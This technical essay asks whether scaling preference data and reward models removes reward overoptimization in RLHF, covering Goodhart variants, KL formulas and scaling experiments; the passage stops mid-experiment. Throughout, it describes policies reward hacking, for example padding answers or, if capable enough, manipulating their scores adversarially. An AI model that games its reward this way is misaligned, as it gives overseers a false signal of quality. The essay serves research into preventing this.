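# Do more data and larger reward models remove Goodhart effects?

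## Reward models, overfitting and Goodhart's law

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, usually a language model, using people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as being helpful or striking the right tone. Developers train a separate reward model to predict these judgements, then train the AI system to score highly on it. The score only approximates what people want, so past some point it can keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this overoptimization and usually explain it with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

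Goodhart effects may come from an ordinary learning problem. The reward model may have been trained on too few judgements and overfitted to accidents of the sample, or it may have been too small to capture the pattern in the judgements. More data would fix the first problem and a larger model the second. But if the judgements themselves are partly at fault, training on more of them only makes the reward model reproduce the same mistake more accurately.

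RLHF is now one of several stages in what Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls post-training, the work done on a model after it has learned to predict text. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding, developers can reward correctness directly, without a reward model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat these checkable rewards as a complement to RLHF because no such program can check for helpfulness, safety or style.

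### From comparisons to a score

The process starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model being trained the "policy" and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy produces two responses to the same prompt, and a labeller records which is better. This record is a preference label. Developers collect comparisons because comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one.

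Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The labeller preferred the second answer, which was more up to date, longer and more careful in tone. The reward model's training data doesn't record which of these differences led to the choice.

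A label also leaves out the margin of victory. To get from wins to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gets a score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Suppose two responses to the same prompt score 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that the first will be preferred 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

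The reward model is usually a pretrained language model whose output layer has been replaced with one that produces a single number. Training adjusts its parameters to reduce the loss $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the reward model gave to the labeller's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if the labeller chose the other. If labellers choose the higher-scoring response in 73 of 100 such comparisons, the loss is lowest when the score difference is about 1. Ordinary disagreement among labellers therefore narrows the difference between scores but, with enough labels, doesn't make the fit inaccurate.

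### Optimizing the score

Once trained, the reward model supplies the proxy reward, the number that developers actually optimize. There are two common ways of doing so.

Best-of-n needs no further training. The policy generates n responses, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Reinforcement learning repeatedly generates responses, scores them, and adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely.

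Both methods move the policy away from where it started, and researchers measure how far with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a starting policy $\pi_0$ and an optimized policy $\pi$, it is

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A post by OpenAI on the mathematics of best-of-n covers the special case where a system keeps drawing until a response falls in some chosen set. The divergence is then minus the log of the set's original probability. If the starting policy hits the set one time in ten, the divergence is log 10, or 2.3 nats.

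For best-of-n the usual formula is

$$D_{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

To derive the formula, let $u$ be the fraction of the policy's draws that score below a given response. For a single draw, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below $u$ only if all n do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$. Averaging $\log(nu^{n-1})$ over that density gives the result.

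The KL divergence for best-of-n sampling is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats at n = 10 and 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats at n = 1,000. Sampling a hundred times as much therefore adds only about 4.5 nats, and reaching 10 nats takes an n of around 60,000. Best-of-n optimizes gently, and the compute needed to optimize further grows quickly.

Strictly, the formula is an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* after several papers had used it as an exact value. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. At most, best-of-n can return the better output every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The correction hardly matters for chatbots. The error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability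 of the most likely response. If no response has a probability above one in a billion, the formula is off by less than 0.002 nats at n = 1,000.

Reinforcement learning has no such natural brake, so developers usually add one. They maximize the proxy reward minus a penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The ideal solution has a simple form:

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

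The exponential amplifies the reward model's errors. If the reward model overrates one response by a single point, the odds of that response against a correctly scored one are too high by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, at $\beta$ = 0.5 and by a factor of about 22,000 at $\beta$ = 0.1. An error that is trivial on average can therefore dominate the output when the policy is optimized for high scores.

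KL divergence measures optimization pressure within a single method, where a higher KL means more pressure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same progress, and they warn against using KL to compare the two methods. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to reward, and that drift still adds to the KL.

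### Overfitting and Goodhart's law

Developers check a reward model for overfitting by comparing its error rate on the preference labels it trained on (training error) with its error rate on labels they set aside (held-out error). A reward model that gets 5% of its training pairs wrong and 30% of the held-out pairs wrong has overfitted, since it has learned chance features of its training sample. If the figures were 30% and 31%, overfitting would not be the problem. The model might be too small, or the labellers might disagree that often. Lambert reports that developers most commonly train a reward model for only one pass through its data, to avoid overfitting.

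In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The familiar wording, which came later, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a more usable definition, in which a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. This ordinary form of the law doesn't specify whether the goal merely stops improving or gets worse, while a stronger version says it gets worse.

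Lambert distinguishes overfitting from overoptimization. In overfitting, training and test error measure the same task on different data, whereas in overoptimization the policy does improve on the proxy, but the proxy only approximates the goal. Gao and colleagues instead treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is performance on a finite sample and the goal is performance in general.

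These views conflict less than they appear to, because RLHF uses two proxies. The collected labels are a proxy for all the labels the same people would have given, and those are a proxy for what the developers want. Overfitting can make a reward model worse at predicting the labels people would have given, but it doesn't affect how well those labels reflect what the developers want.

### Four kinds of error

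Schulman (2023), in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, described RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between the desired result and the achieved one. The reward model's part of that chain splits up fairly cleanly. Write $u$ for the score that the developers would want a response to have, and $\hat r$ for the score that it gets. In between, imagine two reward models that nobody can build. One, $r_m$, has the same size as the real one but unlimited labels of the same kind. The other, $r_\infty$, has unlimited labels and unlimited size. Then

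$$\hat r - u = (\hat r - r_m) + (r_m - r_\infty) + (r_\infty - u)$$

The first bracket is finite-sample error, which arises because the reward model was trained on a limited number of labels. For example, paid labellers might rate a chatbot's answers, and in the few dozen comparisons about tax, the better answer might happen to open with "Certainly!" more often than not. The reward model would then score answers higher for using the word.

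The middle bracket is capacity error, which occurs when the reward model is too small to represent the pattern in the labels. For example, labellers reliably mark down code with a subtle bug, but the reward model cannot detect such bugs and scores the neatness of the layout instead.

The last bracket is label error, a systematic difference between what the labels reward and what the developers want. The labellers have two minutes per comparison and no time to look up sources, so they prefer a confident answer with an invented reference to an honest "I'm not sure". Random slips by individual labellers are not part of label error, because they average out. Gao and colleagues also distinguish a reward model's mismatch with its labels from the labels' mismatch with human intent. Their experiments leave out the second mismatch by design, since a large fixed reward model replaces the humans and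 its score, the gold reward, is treated as the truth.

The coverage gap is the finite-sample error on responses that optimization reaches but the labelled data does not cover, and it behaves very differently from the rest of the finite-sample error. Suppose the labellers saw only answers of 50 to 400 words, and the longer answer was usually better. The reward model might then give its top score to an answer of 3,000 words. Gao and colleagues also use length as an example, and report seeing optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would do. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this error as decision-dependent, because optimizing the policy changes which responses it gives, and therefore where the reward model has to extrapolate.

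Held-out error reflects finite-sample error on familiar responses and capacity error, but it is a poor guide to the other half of this list because the held-out pairs come from the same policy and labellers as the training pairs. A reward model could predict the held-out preferences almost perfectly and still fail on the 3,000-word answer or prefer the invented reference.

What could scale do about each error? Here, "more labels" means additional labels from the same labellers, following the same instructions, on responses from the same source.

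| Error | More labels | Larger reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-sample error | Reduces it | May help or hurt |
| Capacity error | No effect | Reduces it |
| Coverage gap | Reduces it, if the labelled responses ever reach the region | Helps only if the larger model extrapolates better |
| Label error | No effect | No effect |

More labels can close the coverage gap in principle, but the number needed can be impractically large if the responses come from the starting policy. Suppose developers collect 10,000 comparisons, which is 20,000 responses, all drawn from that policy. Optimization then confines the policy to a set of responses, at a KL divergence of 10 nats from the starting policy. The starting policy produces a response in that set about once in 22,000 (e^10) draws, so the whole dataset probably contains one example or none. Each further nat multiplies the number of labels needed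 by about 2.7. Labeling the optimized policy's own responses is a more practical way to close the gap.

The errors also interact. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a reward model with limited capacity can't fit every response well, and that training favours the responses in its data. The small model that best fits the starting policy's responses is generally not the one that best fits the optimized policy's responses. So even with unlimited labels, RLHF may fail to reach the best policy. A reward model large enough to capture the whole pattern would avoid this trade-off, and unlimited labels covering every response would then be enough for it to match the labellers everywhere, including where the labellers are wrong.

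Lambert also lists training the policy too hard against the reward model, a source of error from Schulman's talk that lies outside the reward model itself. Stopping earlier limits the damage from every error in the table, but it also gives up any real improvement that further training would have brought.

Lambert considers it an open research question which errors cause the failures people see in practice. More data and larger reward models can remove nearly all Goodhart effects only if finite-sample error, capacity error and the coverage gap make up nearly all of the difference between proxy and goal, and if developers can afford to reduce them. If label error makes up a substantial share, more of the same feedback cannot reduce the difference below a certain level.

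## The argument that overoptimization is overfitting

The optimistic view treats overoptimization as a kind of overfitting. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Overfitting is a case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample.
2. Overfitting shrinks with more data and, often, with much larger models.
3. Reward-model overoptimization has the same cause.
4. So overoptimization shrinks by the same means.

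The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued for the first two premises in a 2022 essay, and Gao and colleagues share the first. Sohl-Dickstein was writing about overfitting and society, with examples such as schools that teach to the test. Extending his argument to reward models requires the third premise, which is the doubtful one.

### Overfitting as a Goodhart effect

Sohl-Dickstein's main example is an image classifier. A researcher wants it to label new photographs correctly but can only train it on a fixed set of old ones, so performance on the old set is the proxy. Once the classifier has learned the patterns that old and new photographs share, further training improves only the proxy.

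The example contains a second proxy, a smoother objective related to accuracy. The researcher trains on it because training works by small adjustments, and accuracy doesn't respond smoothly to those. More photographs make the training set more representative, but they don't turn the smoother objective into accuracy. The difference is harmless for classifiers because, with unlimited data and a large enough model, the usual objective also yields the most accurate classifier, but other proxies don't come with this guarantee.

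Sohl-Dickstein also proposes a "strong version" of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing a proxy effectively enough makes results on the goal worse, often much worse than if people had done nothing. He distinguishes this from overfitting, which only means that results look better on the proxy than on the goal. The first premise therefore explains why a gap opens between the two, but not why quality falls.

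His toy experiment illustrates the second premise. Three models fit the same ten data points. A model with 4 parameters has too few to pass through every point, and it gives a smooth approximation. A model with 10 parameters passes through all ten points but swings wildly elsewhere. A model with 10,000 parameters passes through them all and stays smooth in between. Overfitting is worst when the number of parameters roughly matches the number of data points. The premise includes the word "often" because even the largest model would overfit if given about 10,000 points, unless something else restrained it.

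Increasing capacity is one of six remedies in the essay. The others are choosing a proxy closer to the goal (often by collecting training examples that resemble real use), penalizing extreme solutions, adding noise, restricting capacity, and stopping early. Sohl-Dickstein considers early stopping the most effective protection against catastrophic overfitting. RLHF already has counterparts to several of these remedies, including the KL penalty.

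He writes that greater capacity works surprisingly well in machine learning and is also the easiest option. But he thinks it would be a terrible idea to make institutions better at pursuing the wrong goals and hope for the best, and he adds that the remedy may not reassure anyone worried about very powerful misaligned AI.

The essay's evidence supports larger reward models more directly than it supports scaling up the whole system. In the toy experiment, the larger model is the one that fits the data, which in RLHF is the reward model. Enlarging the policy is different because the policy searches for high scores and can find the reward model's mistakes.

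### The case for a common cause

Sampling error in a few labels is enough to cause overoptimization. Suppose response A is 2 points better than response C, so labellers prefer A 88% of the time. They have compared A with a third response, B, a thousand times, but with C only once, and C happened to win. Training reduces the loss on that label by raising C's score. No other label lowers it, so the best-fitting score for C is infinite, and a policy optimized against that score will always choose C.

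More labels quickly fix this. C wins a single comparison 12% of the time, but it wins a majority of eleven comparisons only about once in 1,300 tries. Without the extra labels, optimization makes the problem much worse. If 1,000 responses as bad as C were each compared once with A, about 120 would appear better than A, and optimization would push the policy toward those 120.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) uses a three-option example of this sort and traces both reward overfitting and overoptimization to the same root cause, which is that the standard loss works poorly when labellers rarely compared some of the options. In its example, the policy ends up choosing an option worth nothing. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) likewise attributes one type of reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in its score, to chance fluctuations where labels are sparse. Both papers propose pessimism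 as a remedy, which means trusting a high score less when few labels support it.

The two problems also share some mathematics. Under moderate optimization pressure, gold reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trace this relation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* to work on selection bias in data analysis, which arises when a researcher tries many analyses on one dataset and keeps the most striking result.

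*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward hacking as a failure to generalize. It defines a reward model's generalization gap as the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimized policy's responses. This is close to the coverage gap. Overfitting ordinarily refers to cases where training and test examples come from the same source, so the term fits only loosely here.

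However, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that overoptimization appears before training has gone through the data even once, which suggests that it is intrinsic to training on preferences rather than a result of overfitting. This is a good argument against blaming memorization, which builds up over repeated passes. It is a weaker argument against blaming finite-sample error in general, because a reward model trained once on each of 10,000 labels is still limited to the information in those labels.

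### Noise that never makes the goal fall

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects into four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. If overoptimization is overfitting, the variants that occur in RLHF should come from finite samples or, under a broader definition of overfitting, from reward models that are too small.

Regressional Goodhart arises when the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Choosing the highest score then selects partly for quality and partly for luck. Let $X$ be the gold reward and $Z$ the noise, independent and normally distributed, each with an average of zero. Gao and colleagues show that a response with proxy reward $\hat x$ has an expected gold reward of

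$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat x] = \hat x \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction is the share of any gain in proxy reward that is real. If the gold reward and the noise both have a variance of 1, the share is 1/2. If the noise instead has a variance of 0.25, the share is 1/1.25, or 0.8.

For best-of-n, the winning score is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean at n = 10, 2.51 at n = 100 and 3.24 at n = 1,000. Multiplying these numbers by the proxy's standard deviation ($\sqrt{2}$ or $\sqrt{1.25}$) gives the expected proxy reward, and multiplying that by the share gives the expected gold reward.

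| n | Proxy reward (noise variance 1) | Gold reward (noise variance 1) | Proxy reward (noise variance 0.25) | Gold reward (noise variance 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.72 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.80 | 2.24 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.62 | 2.90 |

With the noisier proxy, half of the apparent gain is luck. Gold reward still rises with n, because the share of the gain that is real is a positive constant. Gaussian noise of this kind makes optimization less efficient but never makes gold reward fall, however strong the optimization.

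Gold reward did fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so they conclude that the noise had some other shape or that another variant was involved. Sohl-Dickstein makes a similar point about the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the top-scoring option to be overrated. It explains the gap between proxy and goal but not why performance on the goal declines. The forum post *Constructing Goodhart* looks for a simple model in which optimizing a close approximation of the goal is worse than not optimizing, and finds that a merely noisy proxy usually doesn't produce this result.

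Some of the noise comes from a finite sample. If it comes from averaging over independent labels, using four times as many labels reduces its variance from 1 to 0.25 and raises gold reward at n = 1,000 by about a quarter. But a preference that labellers share and that is unrelated to quality, such as a liking for bullet points, can also act like noise in the formula, and more labels don't remove it. Manheim and Garrabrant regard regressional Goodhart as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

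The result also depends on the noise having thin tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, proxy reward can grow without limit while the goal ends up no better than at the start. Suppose one response in a million mistakenly gets 1,000 points. Raising its frequency to 1% adds about 10 points to the average score but only 0.08 nats of KL divergence, so a KL penalty barely discourages it.

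Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in real reward models. Starling 7B's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. An adversarial search on the same two models also gained little reward. Using the best input it found 1% of the time would increase KL divergence by about 13 nats and reward by less than 0.03 points. These results are somewhat reassuring about those models, but the theorem that light-tailed error is safe assumes that the error is independent of true quality, which the researchers doubt holds in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the independence assumption in *The Strong, weak and benign Goodhart's law* and still found an example of overoptimization with heavy-tailed error.

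### Errors at the extremes

In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches responses for which the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Suppose a reward model was trained only on answers of 50 to 400 words. Let $L$ be the length in hundreds of words, and suppose true quality is $L - L^2/20$, which peaks at 1,000 words and then declines. Between 50 and 400 words, the best straight line fits this curve to within about 0.1 points. At 3,000 words, the line predicts a quality of 23, but the true value is −15. A policy that optimizes this prediction will write ever longer answers, which will get worse once they pass 1,000 words.

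Manheim and Garrabrant call this "model insufficiency" and attribute it to too few observations or too simple a model. These are finite-sample error and capacity error, so the third premise holds here. Given enough labels, a reward model that could represent curves would learn the bend from short answers alone.

They distinguish this from a change of regime, where the relationship is different at the extremes. A wind gauge might be accurate up to its design limit and read too low beyond it. Similarly, an app might cut off answers at 1,000 words, so that anything important after that point is lost. Labels on 400-word answers would not reveal the cut-off, however many were collected, but labels on 3,000-word answers could if the labellers saw what users would see.

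The extremal variant matters most for the optimistic argument because Gao and colleagues expect it to be the main reason gold reward fell in their experiments. If they are right, better coverage or a larger reward model can reduce the errors that caused much of the decline, though their experiments deliberately excluded label error.

### Causes and adversaries

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. In an example from Gao and colleagues, informative answers tend to be long, so the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores. The policy then writes longer answers that contain no more information.

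This variant can occur even with a large sample, because the correlation in the labels may be real. More labels help if they include enough long, empty answers for the reward model to tell length from information. The optimization method also matters. Best-of-n selects among answers that the starting policy would have written anyway, and among those, longer answers still tend to contain more information. Reinforcement learning can weaken or remove that correlation by training the policy to pad its answers.

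If the labels themselves reward the feature, no amount of them will separate it from quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents the reward as a weighted mix of true acceptability $q$ and a spurious feature $s$:

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5. A plain answer with $q$ = 0.8 and $s$ = 0.1 gets a reward of 0.45, while a padded answer with $q$ = 0.6 and $s$ = 0.9 gets 0.75. Optimization shifts the policy towards the padded answer and lowers acceptability, even if the reward model estimates $r$ perfectly. This is label error and a counterexample to the third premise.

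Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. The standard illustration is the story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras for the reward. In RLHF, the agent could be a policy capable enough to manipulate its score deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that their scaling laws might break down for stronger ones. More data can leave such a policy fewer errors to exploit, but the cause is the policy's strategy rather than a finite sample.

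In a forum discussion, one commenter said that Goodhart's law and overfitting are the same thing. Another objected that Goodhart's law is broader, because its standard examples include people trying to break the proxy in ways that have no equivalent in overfitting. A defender of the argument can accept this objection, since the first premise is only that overfitting is one case of Goodhart's law, and the conclusion depends only on reward-model overoptimization being overfitting.

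The reply's logic is sound, but whether the third premise is true depends on evidence. In a separate discussion of the paper by Gao and colleagues, a commenter suggested that simplifying the learned reward, as is done to prevent overfitting, might be a general solution. The answer was that this fails when the simplest rule that fits the training data is a bad one, or when the data is wrong.

### Three senses of "dissolve"

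Even where the third premise holds, the conclusion says only that overoptimization shrinks. People who expect scale to dissolve the problem could mean any of three things:

- Later peak: gold reward still peaks and then falls, but the peak comes at a higher optimization pressure.
- No decline in practice: gold reward doesn't fall at any pressure that developers use.
- Same optimum: the policy that maximizes the proxy reward also maximizes the goal.

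The argument most directly supports a later peak. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the KL divergence that a dataset can support grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 10,000 comparisons to a million adds about 4.6 nats. The theory assumes that labels follow the gold reward, apart from random noise, so it describes a favourable case.

Whether gold reward declines in practice depends on how hard developers optimize as well as on the reward model. If gold reward peaks at 8 nats under best-of-n, a system that draws 1,000 responses (5.9 nats) stays short of the peak, and one that draws 60,000 (10 nats) passes it. A reward model that was good enough last year can become inadequate simply because computing power has become cheaper and developers optimize harder.

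Requiring the proxy to have the same optimum as the gold reward is much stricter than requiring that gold reward not decline. With Gaussian noise, gold reward never declines at any optimization pressure, yet the response with the highest proxy reward is often not the best one. Aouad and colleagues also cite a 2022 result by Skalse and others about "unhackable" proxies, where no change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Apart from trivial cases, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward does, which no finite number of noisy labels can guarantee.

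## What happened when the reward model and its dataset were scaled

If overoptimization is a kind of overfitting, larger reward models and more data should at least let optimization go further before gold reward peaks. Gao and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training reward models of different sizes on different amounts of data, optimizing against each one, and recording when gold reward started to fall. Later studies use their design and equations. The 2022 models are small by the standards of 2026, so the shape of the curves matters more than the exact numbers.

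### A reward model in place of people

Human judges would have made the experiment too expensive, because the effects are small and each point on a curve needs many comparisons. The gold model that stood in for them had 6 billion (6B) parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on human comparisons for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The experiment had four steps:

1. A 1.2B policy, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions.
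2. The gold model scored each pair, and the response with the higher score always won. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers set aside 10,000 for validation.
3. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000.
4. They optimized the policy against each proxy, with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

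They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

This design suits the optimistic argument because it excludes label error and random disagreement among labellers, so any flaw in a proxy comes from its limited data or size.

### Two fitted formulas

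For a small change to the policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change. The researchers therefore measured distance by its square root, $d = \sqrt{D_{KL}}$. Gold reward under best-of-n followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and under reinforcement learning

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes gold reward rise faster, and a larger $\beta$ makes the curve bend down sooner. Both are fitted separately for each method. This $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty, which is usually also written $\beta$.

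Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several against their data, not by deriving them. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. But the reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small changes. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ fixed this but made the predictions at high KL substantially worse.

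Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) later partly derived the form of the best-of-n formula in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. They studied the idealized policy that reweights responses by an exponential of the proxy reward, and proved that under gentle optimization, expected quality rises by $A\sqrt{D_{KL}} + B\,D_{KL}$ plus smaller terms. This is the best-of-n formula with $A$ for $\alpha$ and $B$ for $-\beta$. The coefficient $A$ is $\sqrt 2$ times the correlation between proxy and quality, times the standard deviation of quality, so a correlation of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 1 give an $A$ of about 1.

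They tested the result on summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. Coefficients estimated from 30% of the items predicted the gain in human ratings on the rest, and did so better than $A$ alone. However, the tests stopped at 0.10 nats, less than the 0.19 that even best-of-2 uses, so they support the start of the curve but don't test the decline. A negative $B$ in this range means that gains are slowing, but doesn't show that they will reverse.

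### Where each curve peaks

Under best-of-n, the slope of the curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$. Setting it to zero gives the position of the peak, its KL divergence and its height:

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad D_{KL}^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta^2}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

Take $\alpha$ = 1 and compare $\beta$ = 0.2 with $\beta$ = 0.1. These values are invented for illustration.

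| KL (nats) | Draws needed | Gold reward, β = 0.2 | Gold reward, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 6.25 | 1,400 | **1.25** | 1.88 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 1.16 | 2.16 |
| 25 | 200 billion | 0 | **2.50** |
| 100 | about 10⁴⁴ | −10 | 0 |

Halving $\beta$ doubles the height of the peak and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs. Gold reward still declines after the peak, returning to its starting value at 100 nats. But a developer using best-of-n would have to draw 200 billion responses to a prompt to reach the decline, and nobody draws that many. A moderate fall in $\beta$ can therefore be enough to remove overoptimization in practice for this method.

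For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, which gives

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad D_{KL}^* = e^{2(\alpha/\beta - 1)}, \qquad R^* = \beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

With the same illustrative values, the peak would be at about 3,000 nats for $\beta$ = 0.2 and 66 million for $\beta$ = 0.1, so coefficients don't carry over from one method to the other. With $\alpha$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 0.5, the peak is at 7.4 nats, with a height of 1.36. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 moves it to 20 nats and raises it to 1.79. For comparison, OpenAI reported that its reinforcement learning runs on tasks such as summarization typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

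### Whether gold reward has to fall

With any positive $\beta$, both formulas eventually decrease. This is a property of the formulas, and not all imperfect proxies behave this way. *Constructing Goodhart* made this point for noise, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an even simpler case. A proxy that overrates every response by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so best-of-n never does any harm.

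Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, worked out what determines how gold reward changes with n in best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n uses only the proxy's ranking, so each response can be represented by its proxy-score percentile $u$ among the starting policy's responses. Let $g(u)$ be the average gold reward at that percentile. The expected gold reward is then the average of $g(u)$ weighted by $nu^{n-1}$, which puts more weight on the top percentiles as n grows. Gold reward therefore falls at high n if the responses that the proxy ranks highest have lower average gold reward than those ranked slightly lower.

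In the toy example, $g$ peaks at the 92nd percentile and drops to zero at the top. The formula gives an expected gold reward of 0.19 for a single draw, 0.68 at n = 12, 0.32 at n = 80 and 0.03 at n = 1,000. Although the proxy ranks responses correctly over 92% of the range, heavy optimization leaves the policy worse than it was at the start.

Khalaf and colleagues list four possible shapes for gold reward as n grows: a steady rise, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and a steady fall. Their theorem is that any bounded gold reward changes direction at most once, but this is too broad. Suppose $g$, the gold reward at each percentile of proxy reward, is 1 between the 40th and 60th percentiles and between the 98th and 99th, and 0 elsewhere. Average gold reward is then 0.21 at n = 1, 0.09 at n = 7, 0.25 at n = 70 and almost 0 at n = 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The theorem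 requires a $g$ that itself changes direction at most once. The smooth curves of 2022 are averages over many prompts, so such irregularities could cancel out.

### Larger reward models

Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2B parameters and the training set at 90,000 comparisons, and found that $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. The decline was roughly logarithmic, with each tenfold increase in parameters lowering $\beta$ by a similar amount. For best-of-n, $\alpha$ also changed smoothly. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every reward model size, so only $\beta$ varied. These trends were regular enough to predict the highest gold reward attainable with a reward model of a given size.

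If the logarithmic trend continued, $\beta$ would reach zero at some finite size and the decline would disappear. The experiment can't show whether that happens, because the largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model. A proxy as large as the gold model would have no capacity error in this set-up, since a model of that size produced the labels. Nobody knows how large a reward model would need to be to represent human judgement equally well.

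*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested another kind of reward model, a language model that reads two stories and writes which is better. A 32B judge, trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories with votes as the preferences, served as the gold model. Smaller judges of 0.6B to 14B learned from its labels, then judged new stories while a policy learned to write. The researchers used the gold model's choices to give the policies Elo scores, the ratings used for chess players.

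Larger judges trained better policies. With a 4B policy, the peak rating was 1,488 under a 4B judge, 1,549 under an 8B judge and 1,719 under a 14B judge. On the usual Elo scale, the 231-point gap between the lowest and highest ratings means that the gold model would prefer the story from the policy trained under the 14B judge 79% of the time. The gains continued even when the judge was much larger than the policy. They were less regular for judges that wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, where the peak rating was slightly higher under the 8B judge (1,507) than under the 14B one (1,451).

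### More labels

In their main experiment on dataset size, Gao and colleagues fixed the reward model at 12 million parameters. More comparisons gave higher gold reward and less overoptimization, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. With less data than that, reward models of every size tested did little better than guessing. Past the threshold, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models didn't need much less data to cross the threshold, though the researchers warn that other internal results at OpenAI contradicted this.

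Fewer labels also mean fewer updates to the model, so the threshold might have reflected too little training rather than too few labels. To check, the researchers tested one pass through 8,000 comparisons against four passes through 2,000, which takes the same number of updates. Validation loss at chance is log 2, or 0.693.

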